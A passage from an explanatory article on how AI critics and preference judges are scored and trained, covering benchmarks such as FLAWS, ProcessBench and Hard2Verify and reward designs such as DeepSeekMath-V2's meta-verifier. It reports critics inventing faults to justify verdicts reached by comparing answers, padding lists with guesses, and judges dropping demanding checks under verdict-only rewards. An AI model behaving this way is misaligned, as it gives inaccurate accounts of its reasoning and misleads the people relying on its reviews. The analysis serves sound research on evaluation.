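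Critics then had to identify subtle errors in arguments that reached the right verdict. The best model succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 77% for arguments that reached the wrong verdict. Human programmers succeeded 26% and 60% of the time. Recchia and colleagues warn that the 26% may mean the programmers disagreed about what the errors were, so 40% may understate the models' ability.

The difficulty of checking depends heavily on what the checker can see. On VerifierBench, gpt-oss-120b rejected only 39% of invalid proofs as a critic. When given the experts' notes, the same model could grade other critics' reasons almost the same way the experts did.

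## What happens when the critic may make only one claim?

A critic can still earn credit by luck when a grader checks its reasons. If it objects to every step, as with the shop solution, it is certain to include the faulty one. The grader is right to credit the matching claim, even though the critic didn't know which of its claims was true.

Limiting the number of claims removes most of that luck. It also suits a reader who has time to check only one passage and needs the critic to choose it.

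### Ten guesses about a scientific paper

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much critics gain from each extra claim. The study started with 623 papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and used language models to plant errors in them.

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 read a paper and listed its main claims.
2. For each claim, the model rewrote one or more passages to introduce a subtle conceptual error that undermined it.
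3. A fresh copy of the same model removed edits that were invalid or looked too easy to spot.
4. Another copy listed every passage that the edit had made wrong, including passages the edit had not touched.
5. A further copy, told that the paper now contained an error, tried to find it. The researchers discarded any error it found.

Filtering out easy errors left only 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's. The final test has 713 altered papers, each with one planted error.

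One paper is about reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's work. In the original, a reviewer's bid on a paper doubles her matching score for it. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1, which is too little to produce the successful collusion the paper reports.

Five critics read the altered papers. Each could quote up to ten passages containing serious errors, with the most serious first. A critic scores a hit at k if any of its first k passages matches one on the list of wrong passages. Two passages match if a program finds their wording similar enough or a language model judges them to be the same. Neither test checks the critic's explanation. In 253 cases where two human annotators agreed, they counted 63 hits and the automatic rule gave 68.

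On the collusion paper, Gemini quoted four passages and missed the altered formula. Grok 4 quoted seven, and the altered formula was the sixth, so Grok 4 scored a hit at k = 6 but not at k = 3.

| Critic | Average passages quoted | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 7.7 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% |
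| Grok 4 | 4.8 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% |

Counting only GPT-5's first passage cuts its score from 39.1% to 9.0%. The next two passages add about 5 points each, the three after that add 3.6 each, and the last four places add 2.3 each. GPT-5 often left some of those last places empty, and each passage it did quote there added about 3.5 points. So after the first few passages, each extra quoted passage added roughly the same amount, and the curve was still rising at the limit. Gemini's curve is flat after k = 6 because it had usually stopped quoting by then.

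The limit also changes the ranking. DeepSeek is second when ten passages are allowed, 12 points ahead of Grok. When only one is allowed, Grok leads DeepSeek by 3 points and is almost level with GPT-5, so much of DeepSeek's advantage comes from longer lists.

The order of a critic's list says only a little about where the error is. When GPT-5 found the planted error within ten passages, it listed that error first 23% of the time, compared with about 12% for a list of that length in random order. For Gemini, the figures are 33% and 26%. Part of the reason is that the critics were told to put the most *serious* error first, and a critic may be more certain of a lesser one.

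These scores understate how often critics would find ordinary errors, since the filters removed the easy ones. They also come from cutting ranked lists short, and a critic that knew it could make only one claim might choose it differently. Because every paper in the test contains a planted error, the scores don't measure how often these critics would object to a sound paper.

### What random passages would earn

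Xi and colleagues capped the number and length of the quoted passages so that a critic couldn't succeed by highlighting the whole paper. They don't report what randomly chosen passages would score, but some hypothetical examples give a rough idea of the score.

| Passages in the paper | Passages that count as wrong | One random passage | Ten random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
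| 300 | 6 | 2% | 19% |
| 100 | 6 | 6% | 48% |

The collusion paper has six passages that count as wrong. If that were typical and papers had about 300 passages, GPT-5's first choice would be 4.5 times as good as chance, but its full list would be only about twice as good. In a paper with 100 passages, ten random choices would beat GPT-5's full list. Papers with appendices are probably closer to 300, but a published baseline would be valuable because the result depends heavily on how many passages count as wrong.

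A critic that has found nothing can do better than choosing at random. Five of the six passages in the collusion paper report its main results, which count as wrong because the altered formula no longer supports them. A critic could have scored a hit by quoting one of these results without noticing that the formula was altered. Since the planted errors all undermine major claims, this might work on other papers too. A fairer baseline would therefore be to quote each paper's main results.

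### One step or none

Mathematical solutions divide into steps more neatly than papers do, so a test can require the critic to give exactly one location. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 solutions that open models wrote for problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. The critic must give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct.

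Experts with doctoral-level training looked for the earliest error in each solution, and at least three had to agree on the same step. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because five annotators could not produce three matching answers. They asked for the earliest error because later steps are hard to judge. If a solution calculates x = 2 when x is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong value.

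The score combines two shares:

E = flawed solutions where the critic names the earliest wrong step ÷ all flawed solutions

C = sound solutions that the critic accepts ÷ all sound solutions

F1 = 2 × E × C ÷ (E + C)

F1 is again the harmonic mean, so a critic that rejects every solution scores 0 however many errors it locates. Llama 3.1 8B almost did this on the school problems. It located the error in 44% of flawed solutions but accepted only 6% of sound ones, for an F1 of 11 out of 100.

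The rule also lowers the score of the critic that solves each problem correctly but invents the fault. It accepts every sound solution, so C = 1, but when it picks a random step in a flawed nine-step solution, it is right only one time in nine. Its F1 is 20, compared with 100 under verdict-only scoring.

"Sound" here means that every step is correct. Among solutions to the hardest problems in the set, 51.8% of those with the right final answer contained an error. A critic that rejects one of these and names the faulty step gets credit, whereas final-answer labels would count the rejection as a false alarm.

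The best critic in the original study, o1-mini, averaged 87.9, and GPT-4o averaged 61.9. Both models are now old. A more lasting limitation is that the scores don't show how often a critic rejected a flawed solution but named the wrong step, because missing the error and misplacing it both count as failures.

### Right verdict, wrong step

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports critics' verdicts separately from the errors they point to. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, most of them proofs. Human annotators spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. Critics also marked every step, and the same marks showed both whether a critic had rejected the solution, by marking any step wrong, and which step it had marked wrong first.

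The shares below follow from the combined scores that they report.

| Critic | Accepts correct solutions | Rejects wrong solutions | Also names the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 80% | 51% |
| o3 | 90% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% | 24% |

GPT-5 named the right step in 72% of its correct rejections, Gemini in 57% and Claude in 41%. Gemini was only 3 points behind GPT-5 at rejecting wrong solutions, but 17 points behind when the critics also had to name the right step.

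When asked directly for one step number, Gemini located the error about as often as before, in 52% of wrong solutions, but it accepted only 52% of correct ones instead of 81%. Pandit and colleagues suggest that marking every step forces a model to inspect each one more closely. Some weaker models, however, did worse when they had to mark every step. For Gemini, at least, it would be better to let the critic examine the whole solution and then count only its first objection.

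A critic's score for locating errors on easier problems did not predict its score on these harder ones. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on the same task here, mainly because weak critics marked nearly every step of the harder solutions correct.

A similar gap appears outside mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests critics on the actions of AI agents that use software tools. The strongest model tested labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error only 65.8% of the time.

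### Knowing the answer without finding the error

A critic might fail to locate an error because it can't solve the problem. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested this by giving models the correct solution to each problem. Every solution they reviewed was wrong, and they only had to name the first wrong step, not judge whether the solution was correct.

Each model looked for the error in a student's wrong solution under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the problem and the wrong solution. In the second, it also saw the dataset's reference solution. In the third, it first used that reference to correct the wrong solution, keeping the student's method and changing as little as possible. The table shows how often each model correctly named the step with the error.

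| Model | School: no help | School: reference | School: corrected version | Competition: no help | Competition: reference | Competition: corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 18% | – | – | 10% | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 43% | 50% | 61% | 20% | 24% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 62% | 65% | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 65% | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 45% | 30% | 19% | 22% | 29% | 21% |

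Even with the reference solution, GPT-4o missed the first error in over half of the competition solutions. A reference can be hard to use because it may solve the problem differently from the student. In one school problem, the student introduces an unknown x and takes six steps, while the reference takes three and has no x. A corrected version of the student's solution follows the same steps, so the first difference between the two shows where the student went wrong.

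The method depends on a good correction. Qwen2.5-Math could solve the problem by itself, but it often left the original error in place and made further false steps to reach the reference answer. Across the models, solving a problem correctly was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's attempt.

These models are dated, but newer ones have trouble too. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave 107 physics solutions with real mistakes to eight critics, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5. On average, the critics rejected 61.9% of the solutions but named the first false step in only 26.1%. Giving them the correct final answer raised the rejection rate by about 22 percentage points and the rate of naming the first false step by about 12. In many of the extra rejections, the critic blamed a step after the real error.

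The researchers then gave the critics correct solutions and told them that a false answer was the right one. Rejections rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new rejections, the critic blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, although the reasoning was sound and the critic could have objected to the final answer instead. This is direct evidence that a critic can reach its verdict by comparing answers and then invent a fault to justify it. Limiting the critic to one claim doesn't prevent this, but the invented fault will usually be in the wrong place.

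### Which error should the claim have to match?

When an answer contains several real errors, a critic limited to one claim can lose credit by choosing one that isn't on the list of known errors. In FLAWS, a critic might rank a genuine flaw in the original paper above the planted one and score nothing at k = 1. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to make this less likely. A test could instead accept any error that experts confirm, though each error added to the list makes a lucky guess more likely to succeed. Even then, a single claim is a poor measure of thoroughness, because a critic that makes only one can't have an error recall above 25% on a program with four bugs.

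Asking for the earliest error makes it clear which error counts, but that error may not be the one that matters. Kong and colleagues marked fatal errors separately for this reason. Under an earliest-error rule, a critic of their proof about the circle would earn credit for naming the slip in step 5 but fail for naming the fatal gap in step 9.

The physics solutions show that this can happen often. Of the 107 flawed ones, 24 still reached the right answer, and the error undermined the argument for that answer in only two of them. In the other 22, the error was corrected within the solution, belonged to an idea that was only being explored, concerned a side remark, or was a calculation slip that didn't change the result.

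Yeadon and colleagues nevertheless label the first false step, because deciding which error caused the wrong answer would take another, less reliable judgment. Even the first false step is hard to agree on. When physicists and a panel of language models both found an error in a solution, they chose the same step only 51% of the time. Some of the critics' apparent failures must therefore be disagreements with a debatable label. On 19 solutions where the label was undisputed, the critics located the error 38% of the time instead of 26%, still far below the rate at which they rejected solutions.

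The earliest error is usually a sensible place to start repairing a solution, because fixing it may fix later steps too. But any fatal error is enough reason not to trust a proof. A benchmark meant to help readers decide whether to trust a proof should therefore accept a claim that names any fatal error, and record minor slips separately.

A critic can also name the right step without understanding the error, so *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) changes ProcessBench's rule to require a valid correction as well. In one example, a critic named the right step in a problem about handshakes, but its correction led to 22 handshakes instead of 12.

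### Luck in short solutions

A single claim can still hit the error in a short solution by luck. In ProcessBench, many errors occur in the early steps, so a critic that always named a common error position would probably beat one that guessed at random. Researchers should report that fixed-position baseline too.

The guessing correction applied earlier to verdicts also works for locations:

corrected score = (L − c) ÷ (1 − c)

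L is the share of errors that the critic locates, and c is the share that random choices would locate. GPT-4o locates 54% of the errors on the school problems and 39% on the competition problems. Correcting for chance lowers these figures to 44% and 33%. The gap narrows from 15 points to 11, so part of it arose because the school problems have shorter solutions, in which a random choice is more likely to find the error.

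Accepting a neighbouring step, to allow for debatable labels, also makes little difference after the correction. When Yeadon and colleagues tried this, the critics' score without the reference answer rose by 11 points, but the chance score rose by 14, so the corrected score stayed almost the same, at 20%.

### Ranked lists and "cannot locate"

If critics rank their claims, evaluators don't have to choose one limit for every use. A journal editor with an hour might check a critic's first three claims, while someone auditing safety-critical code might check all ten. Reporting the score for the first k claims, at each value of k, shows both how well the critic does at the number they would check. An average across all values of k hides those differences. Xi and colleagues rank DeepSeek above Grok by such an average, but they recommend Grok over DeepSeek when people have little time to check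 claims.

A critic can also make its own list and report only the best candidate. The method in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) uses a shortlist of five steps but is scored on whether it identifies the exact first error. The critic can therefore search more widely without getting credit for a longer answer.

Neither approach helps a critic that has good reason to think an answer is wrong but can't find the error. In ProcessBench, this critic must either guess a step or return −1, which means "not found" in the prompt but is scored as accepting the answer. A third option, "wrong, but I cannot locate the error", would let the critic give its verdict without encouraging it to invent an error.

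How much "cannot locate" should earn depends on how easy the flawed step is to guess. Suppose a critic earns 1 point for naming the flawed step, 0 for naming any other step, and 0.3 for answering "cannot locate" on a wrong solution. It then gains by naming a step only if it is more than 30% confident in that step. With six steps, a blind guess is right 17% of the time, so "cannot locate" scores higher on average. With three steps, a blind guess is right 33% of the time, so guessing scores slightly higher than the honest answer.

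The 0.3 still gives credit for a verdict alone, so a critic could earn it on every wrong solution without reading any of the steps. Reporting those answers in a separate column would let readers decide whether to count them, depending on whether they need the error identified or only a verdict.

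## What does a critic learn when only its verdict is rewarded?

Verdict-only scoring can do more harm in training than in a benchmark. A benchmark that credits an invented flaw overstates how good the critic is, but training on the same rule makes the critic more likely to invent flaws again, because training reinforces whatever earned credit.

### How the reward reaches an invented flaw

In reinforcement learning, a critic writes several critiques of the same answer, a rule gives each one a reward, and the training procedure makes the better-rewarded critiques more likely. Most of the studies below use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which in its usual form compares each reward with the rest of the group:

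advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

The training algorithm then applies the same advantage to every word of the critique, making the words more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a critic attempts the shop problem five times, producing critiques A to D and a fifth, E, that accepts the wrong total of $54.60. The table compares the verdict-only reward with a rule that gives full credit for naming the real error, half credit for naming it among false claims, and nothing otherwise.

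| Critique | Verdict-only reward | Advantage | Reward with reasons checked | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, names the real error | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +1.75 |
| B, invents an error | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| C, nitpick and vague claim | 1 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| D, objects to every step | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| E, accepts the answer | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.75 |

Under the verdict-only reward, the false claim that 25% of $80 is $24 gets the same advantage as the claim that names the real error, so training makes both more likely.

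When a critic rejects a wrong answer, a verdict-only reward gives it the same credit whether it found a real error or invented one. The reward doesn't favour invention, though. A critic that invents a flaw in a correct answer and rejects it earns nothing, and over many answers a critic that finds real errors should reach more correct verdicts than one that guesses. What the critic learns therefore depends on how closely good reasons and correct verdicts go together in its training data. If 80% of the training answers are wrong, a critic can collect 80% of the available reward by rejecting everything.

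Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that the link between a correct verdict and a sound critique is weak whenever there are only two possible verdicts. They had models solve competition mathematics problems and also choose the better of two responses to a request. In mathematics, models very rarely reached correct answers through invalid reasoning. When choosing between responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct choices, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 34%, and a small specialised model with 44%. The contrast may be smaller on harder mathematics, since the weak geometry solver that Yue and Qu studied usually reached its right answers through flawed reasoning.

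### DeepSeekMath-V2 and its second check

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into the problem while training a model to check proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts score model-written proofs of contest problems. A complete, rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The critic had to summarise the issues it found and predict the score:

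reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

Format is 1 if the response contains a set opening phrase and a score in the right place, and 0 otherwise. The researchers included it to make the critic report issues, but it doesn't test whether those issues are real.

It is harder to guess the right score by luck when there are three possible scores instead of two. But with partial credit, a critic can play it safe by always predicting 0.5, which never earns less than half the reward. It could often support that score with a nitpick about an omitted detail.

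Shao and colleagues themselves identified the larger weakness, which is that a critic gets the full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if it hallucinated every issue it reports. They added meta-verification as a second check.

1. They trained a first critic with the reward above.
2. Experts read its analyses and graded each one 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. The researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the critic's analysis.
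4. They then trained the critic with the meta-verifier's grade as an extra factor in the reward:

reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × meta-verifier's grade

An analysis gets 0 if every defect it reports is invalid and 0.5 if only some are. If all are valid, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it describes something inaccurately or its score doesn't fit the defects. The meta-verifier ignores errors the critic missed, since the score term is meant to penalize those.

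Consider a proof with a fatal flaw, so the expert score is 0. The table assumes that the meta-verifier applies the rubric correctly.

| What the critic reports | Predicted score | Reward before | Meta-verifier's grade | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One invented issue | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The fatal error and nine invented issues | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No issues | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
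| A real but minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No issues | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A critique with only an invented issue now earns nothing. A scattershot critique that includes the real error still earns half the reward, however many false issues it contains. Read literally, the rubric also gives half the reward to a critic that predicts 0 without reporting any issue, which works much like a "cannot locate" option.

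The meta-verifier is supposed to fix a weakness in the critic's reward, but its own training reward has the same weakness. That reward compares the meta-verifier's predicted grade with the expert's and ignores its reasons, so the meta-verifier can also reach the right grade for the wrong reason. This matters less here because the critic's reward uses only the meta-verifier's grade, not its reasons.

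On held-out proofs, the average grade of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But the grades came from the same meta-verifier that the researchers had trained the critic to score well with, so some of the rise could come from the critic learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Experts could check this by grading a sample of analyses from before and after that training, without knowing which critic wrote each one.

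Shao and colleagues don't report how often the first critic invented issues, and it can't be worked out from the averages. An imperfect analysis loses either half a mark or a whole one, so an average of 0.85 means that 15% to 30% of analyses lost marks, and an average of 0.96 means that 4% to 8% did. Some of those analyses may have lost marks for an inaccurate description or an ill-fitting score instead of an invented issue. The averages also include analyses that reported no issues, so the share that lost marks could be higher among those that reported some.

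The study also reports no grade for the model before its first round of training. It therefore gives some evidence that rewarding valid issues improved the analyses, but no evidence that rewarding scores alone had made them worse.

DeepSeek had a practical reason to care about invented issues, because it used the critic to train a second model to write proofs. That model revised its proofs in response to the issues reported, so an invented issue could lead it to rewrite a sound step. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced expert labels with automatic ones. They gave a proof a low score only if enough of the analyses behind that score passed a majority vote of meta-verification. They say these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure.

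### Can rewarding the reason improve the verdict?

Kong and colleagues trained a proof critic from Intern-S2-Preview-35B in two separate runs. One run rewarded only the verdict. The other used VerifierBench's four-grade scale, which also rewarded the critic for naming the errors that experts had marked. They tested both critics on 94 proofs not used in training.

| Training reward | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs | Balanced F1 |
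|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Verdict and reason | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |

Rewarding the reason gave better verdicts than rewarding the verdict alone, but the evidence is weak. If about half of the 94 proofs are invalid, the 4.8-point difference in rejections is about two proofs. All the columns measure verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the critic's reasons were true under either reward.

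Both runs made the critic about ten points less likely to accept a valid proof, so part of the gain on invalid proofs came from rejecting proofs more readily. Kong and colleagues warn that most of the proofs their experts annotated were invalid, which can bias a critic toward rejection. When they later added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models had checked, acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%.

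On the four-grade scale, a critique that rejects a flawed proof for an invented fault earns 0.5. GRPO compares rewards within a group, so this does little harm when most of the group's critiques name the fatal error and earn 0.75 or 1. The critique with the invented fault then scores below average and becomes less likely. But if none of the critiques finds the error, rejections with invented faults earn 0.5 and acceptances earn 0, so training reinforces inventing faults on proofs that are too hard for the critic. DeepSeek's reward avoids this by giving both 0, provided the meta-verifier recognises that the fault is invented.

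A training signal based on verdicts doesn't always leave a critic much worse at locating errors. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained critics to imitate written reviews of mathematical solutions, without reinforcement learning. A model wrote 16 reviews of each solution. One method kept a random review whose verdict agreed with the majority, and another kept one that agreed with the majority about every step. The resulting critics scored 66.6 and 67.5, respectively, on ProcessBench, where they had to name the earliest wrong step.

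Giving the reviewing model the correct final answer was slightly less effective, at 66.4. The model tended to approve flawed steps when a solution's answer was right and to condemn sound steps when the answer was wrong. The critics in *ScalePRM* then trained on reviews containing these mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues also saw critics condemn sound steps when misled with a false answer.

### Preference judges before and after training

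The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from preference judges, models that read two responses to a request and judge which is better. Developers use their verdicts as rewards when they train chat models. This evidence applies imperfectly to critics because a judge may praise a response as well as criticise one. A preference can also have several legitimate reasons, so a reason that differs from the reference may still be sound.

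In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models as judges. One version of the training rewarded every correct verdict, while the other rewarded a correct verdict only if the judge's reason also matched a reference. The table shows the share of correct verdicts whose reasons did not match.

| Model and test set | Before training | Verdict rewarded | Verdict and reason rewarded |
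|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 24.6% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 45.2% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |

Verdict-only training made the larger judge's reasons worse on all three test sets, by 7 to 9 percentage points, while its verdict accuracy improved by at most 1.4 points. With the smaller judge, the changes were small and one was in the opposite direction. So verdict-only training can damage a judge's reasons, but doesn't always.

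Gemini 3 Pro graded the reasons and also wrote the references. For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, it was shown which response was preferred and had to explain why, so it may have rationalised some of the labels. For HelpSteer3, Gemini started from human reviewers' comments, so that evidence is better. The judges in the last column were also trained on references by Gemini, so part of their improvement may come from learning to give the kinds of reasons Gemini gives.

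Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split human reviewers' explanations into separate points and measured the share that an AI judge's reasons covered. On general requests, the original model's reasons covered 25.1% of the points. Training that rewarded only verdicts lowered this to 21.1%, and rewarding reasons as well raised it to 37.2%. On creative writing, which had different annotators, the figures were 23.9%, 16.8% and 25.3%, in the same order.

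The two training runs earned nearly the same verdict reward throughout, so anyone watching only that reward would have missed the difference in reasons. Under verdict-only training, judges gave specific evidence less often and made more remarks such as "the code has a logical error" without saying where the error was. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When reasons were rewarded, it fell below 0.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge gives up demanding checks when superficial cues earn about as much reward.

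One of their examples shows how such a cue works, although the judge in it, OpenAI's o3-mini, wasn't part of the training experiment. Someone asked for short advertisements for "Tips", with a limit of 100. The better response kept each advertisement under 100 characters and the other didn't. o3-mini chose the better response, but it did so partly because of a heading in that response, "Under 100 Characters", and never checked the length.

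These reasons resemble critique C of the shop problem more than critique B. The study shows judges becoming vaguer, but it doesn't measure how many of their specific claims were false.

Its reward for reasons doesn't remove the advantage of a long list, either. The researchers multiply the verdict reward by average precision, a measure that favours matching reasons near the top. Suppose the human reviewers gave two reasons and the judge lists four, of which two match:

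matches in places 1 and 2: (1/1 + 2/2) ÷ 2 = 1

matches in places 3 and 4: (1/3 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.42

Two false reasons reduce the reward by more than half if they come first in a judge's list, but don't reduce it if they come last. A judge can therefore add guesses to the end of its list without losing reward. The researchers limited the list's length during evaluation but not during training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that rewarding recall, the share of human points covered, also tends to let models raise the reward in unintended ways.

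Dropping the verdict from the reward doesn't work. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons. When they rewarded both, two judges scored 79.1% and 82.0% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, compared with 70.0% and 75.7% when they rewarded only the verdict. These gains are larger than the one in Kong and colleagues' proof experiment.

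The judges' training also affected the chat models that learned from them. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same 8B model and averaged its scores on eight tests. With the small judge, the model averaged 58.1 when the judge was untrained, 57.6 when the judge had been rewarded only for its verdicts, and 59.7 when it had been rewarded for its reasons too. With the larger judge, the corresponding averages were 59.1, 59.4 and 61.7.

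### Learning what a critique should cover

Rewards based on human reasons need human critiques, which are expensive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, an October paper, used 12,000 comparisons that came with human critiques and 48,000 that came only with a label for the better response. A helper model learned from the human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper then marked each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect:

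key-point score = 2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique covers two of four key points, misses one and misstates one, its score is 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. Misstating a point lowers the score more than leaving it out. A judge's reward is 1 plus a weighted share of this score if its verdict is right, and zero if the verdict is wrong, however good the critique.

The formula counts only the judge's rulings on the listed key points. A critique that covers all four and adds five invented flaws about other matters would still score 1, so this reward penalizes omissions and misstatements but not every invented flaw.

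To test what the key-point score contributed, Li and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with and without it. Among correct verdicts, the share with unreliable critiques was 17.1% with the score in the reward and 25.8% without it. GPT-5.5 graded the critiques and called one unreliable if its main arguments agreed too little with a human reviewer's. When every attempt at a comparison had reached the wrong verdict, the run without the score still used the key points to guide a new attempt, so it wasn't purely verdict-only. The gap is therefore the effect of the added reward, not of the whole method.

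The effect on verdicts was less consistent across methods. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of comparisons for EnGRICH, verdict-only training, and the method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which rewards similarity to human critiques.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Similarity to human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
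| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In its own paper, the similarity method beat verdict-only training on HelpSteer3 with two other models. In this comparison, run by researchers with a competing method, it made almost no difference. Rewarding reasons therefore doesn't automatically improve verdicts, and some of EnGRICH's gain may come from its guided attempts.

Li and colleagues also gave the critiques to two separate models, which used them to revise answers to mathematics, programming and open-ended questions. EnGRICH's critiques improved the answers more than critiques from the other training methods did. Unlike verdict accuracy, this test measures whether a critique's reasons help in fixing an answer.

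## Which scoring rules remove the unearned credit, and what do they get wrong?

The shop problem shows how much credit each alternative to verdict-only scoring would remove. Critique A names the real error in step 3, B invents an error in step 1, C combines a nitpick with a vague remark about rounding, and D objects to all six steps. The table gives each critique's credit out of 1.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | D |
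|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any claim matches the real error | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One claim must match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claim precision and error recall combined | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Correction succeeds, if the critic follows its own critique | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correction succeeds, if the critic solves the problem afresh | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A checkable witness is supplied | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

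These scores depend on several assumptions.

- **Matching:** The list of known errors contains only the one in step 3, and the grader makes no mistakes.
- **One claim:** The grader reads only the first claim. D's first claim is about step 1. If D picked one of its six claims at random, it would average 0.17.
- **Combined score:** This is the harmonic mean of claim precision and error recall. D has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, which gives 0.29.
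- **Correction:** A critic that follows its critique acts on every claim. B then arrives at $50.40, and C leaves the wrong total of $54.60 unchanged. D has to change step 1, which was right. If D acted only on its claim about step 3, it would get full credit. A critic that solves the problem afresh gets the correct $56.70.
- **Witness:** The critic backs each claim with a calculation where it can, and a judge upholds the critique if at least one claim proves a real error. A limit on the number of claims could reduce D's credit to 0.

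B and C get credit only under verdict-only scoring or when the critic solves the problem afresh. The rules disagree mostly about D.

Correct answers contain no error to match, so a benchmark that scores only the verdict on those answers can still give credit to a critique that invents a flaw.

### Grading the corrected answer

A critique that identifies the real error should help someone fix the answer, so Tang and colleagues score the correction in their RealCritic benchmark. The critic checks a solution step by step, stops at the first error and gives its step number. It then writes a corrected solution that keeps the steps before the error, and the benchmark grades only the final answer. If the critic accepts the original solution, it repeats the original answer.

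In one example, Dennis and Edward each need 48 minutes to mow a lawn, and Shawn needs 24. The solution calculates that together they can mow 9 lawns in two hours, because it rounds Dennis's and Edward's totals down from 2.5 lawns each to 2. The critic objects that partly mowed lawns count when people work together, then adds up the three mowing rates and gets the correct answer, 10.

This rule doesn't require annotated errors or a comparison of two critiques' wording. It also penalizes a critic for damaging sound work. About half of RealCritic's solutions are correct, so a critic that approves everything scores 50%. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored only 38%, which is lower than if it had left every solution alone.

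The weakness is that the same model writes the critique and the correction, so it can ignore its own critique, solve the problem afresh and submit that answer. The critic that solves every problem correctly and invents the fault would score 100%, as it does under verdict-only scoring. More generally, a critic that always ignored the solution under review would get the same score as it does for solving the problems directly. Tang and colleagues also measured direct problem-solving, so the two scores can be compared.

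| Model | Solves the problems directly | Critiques and corrects a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |

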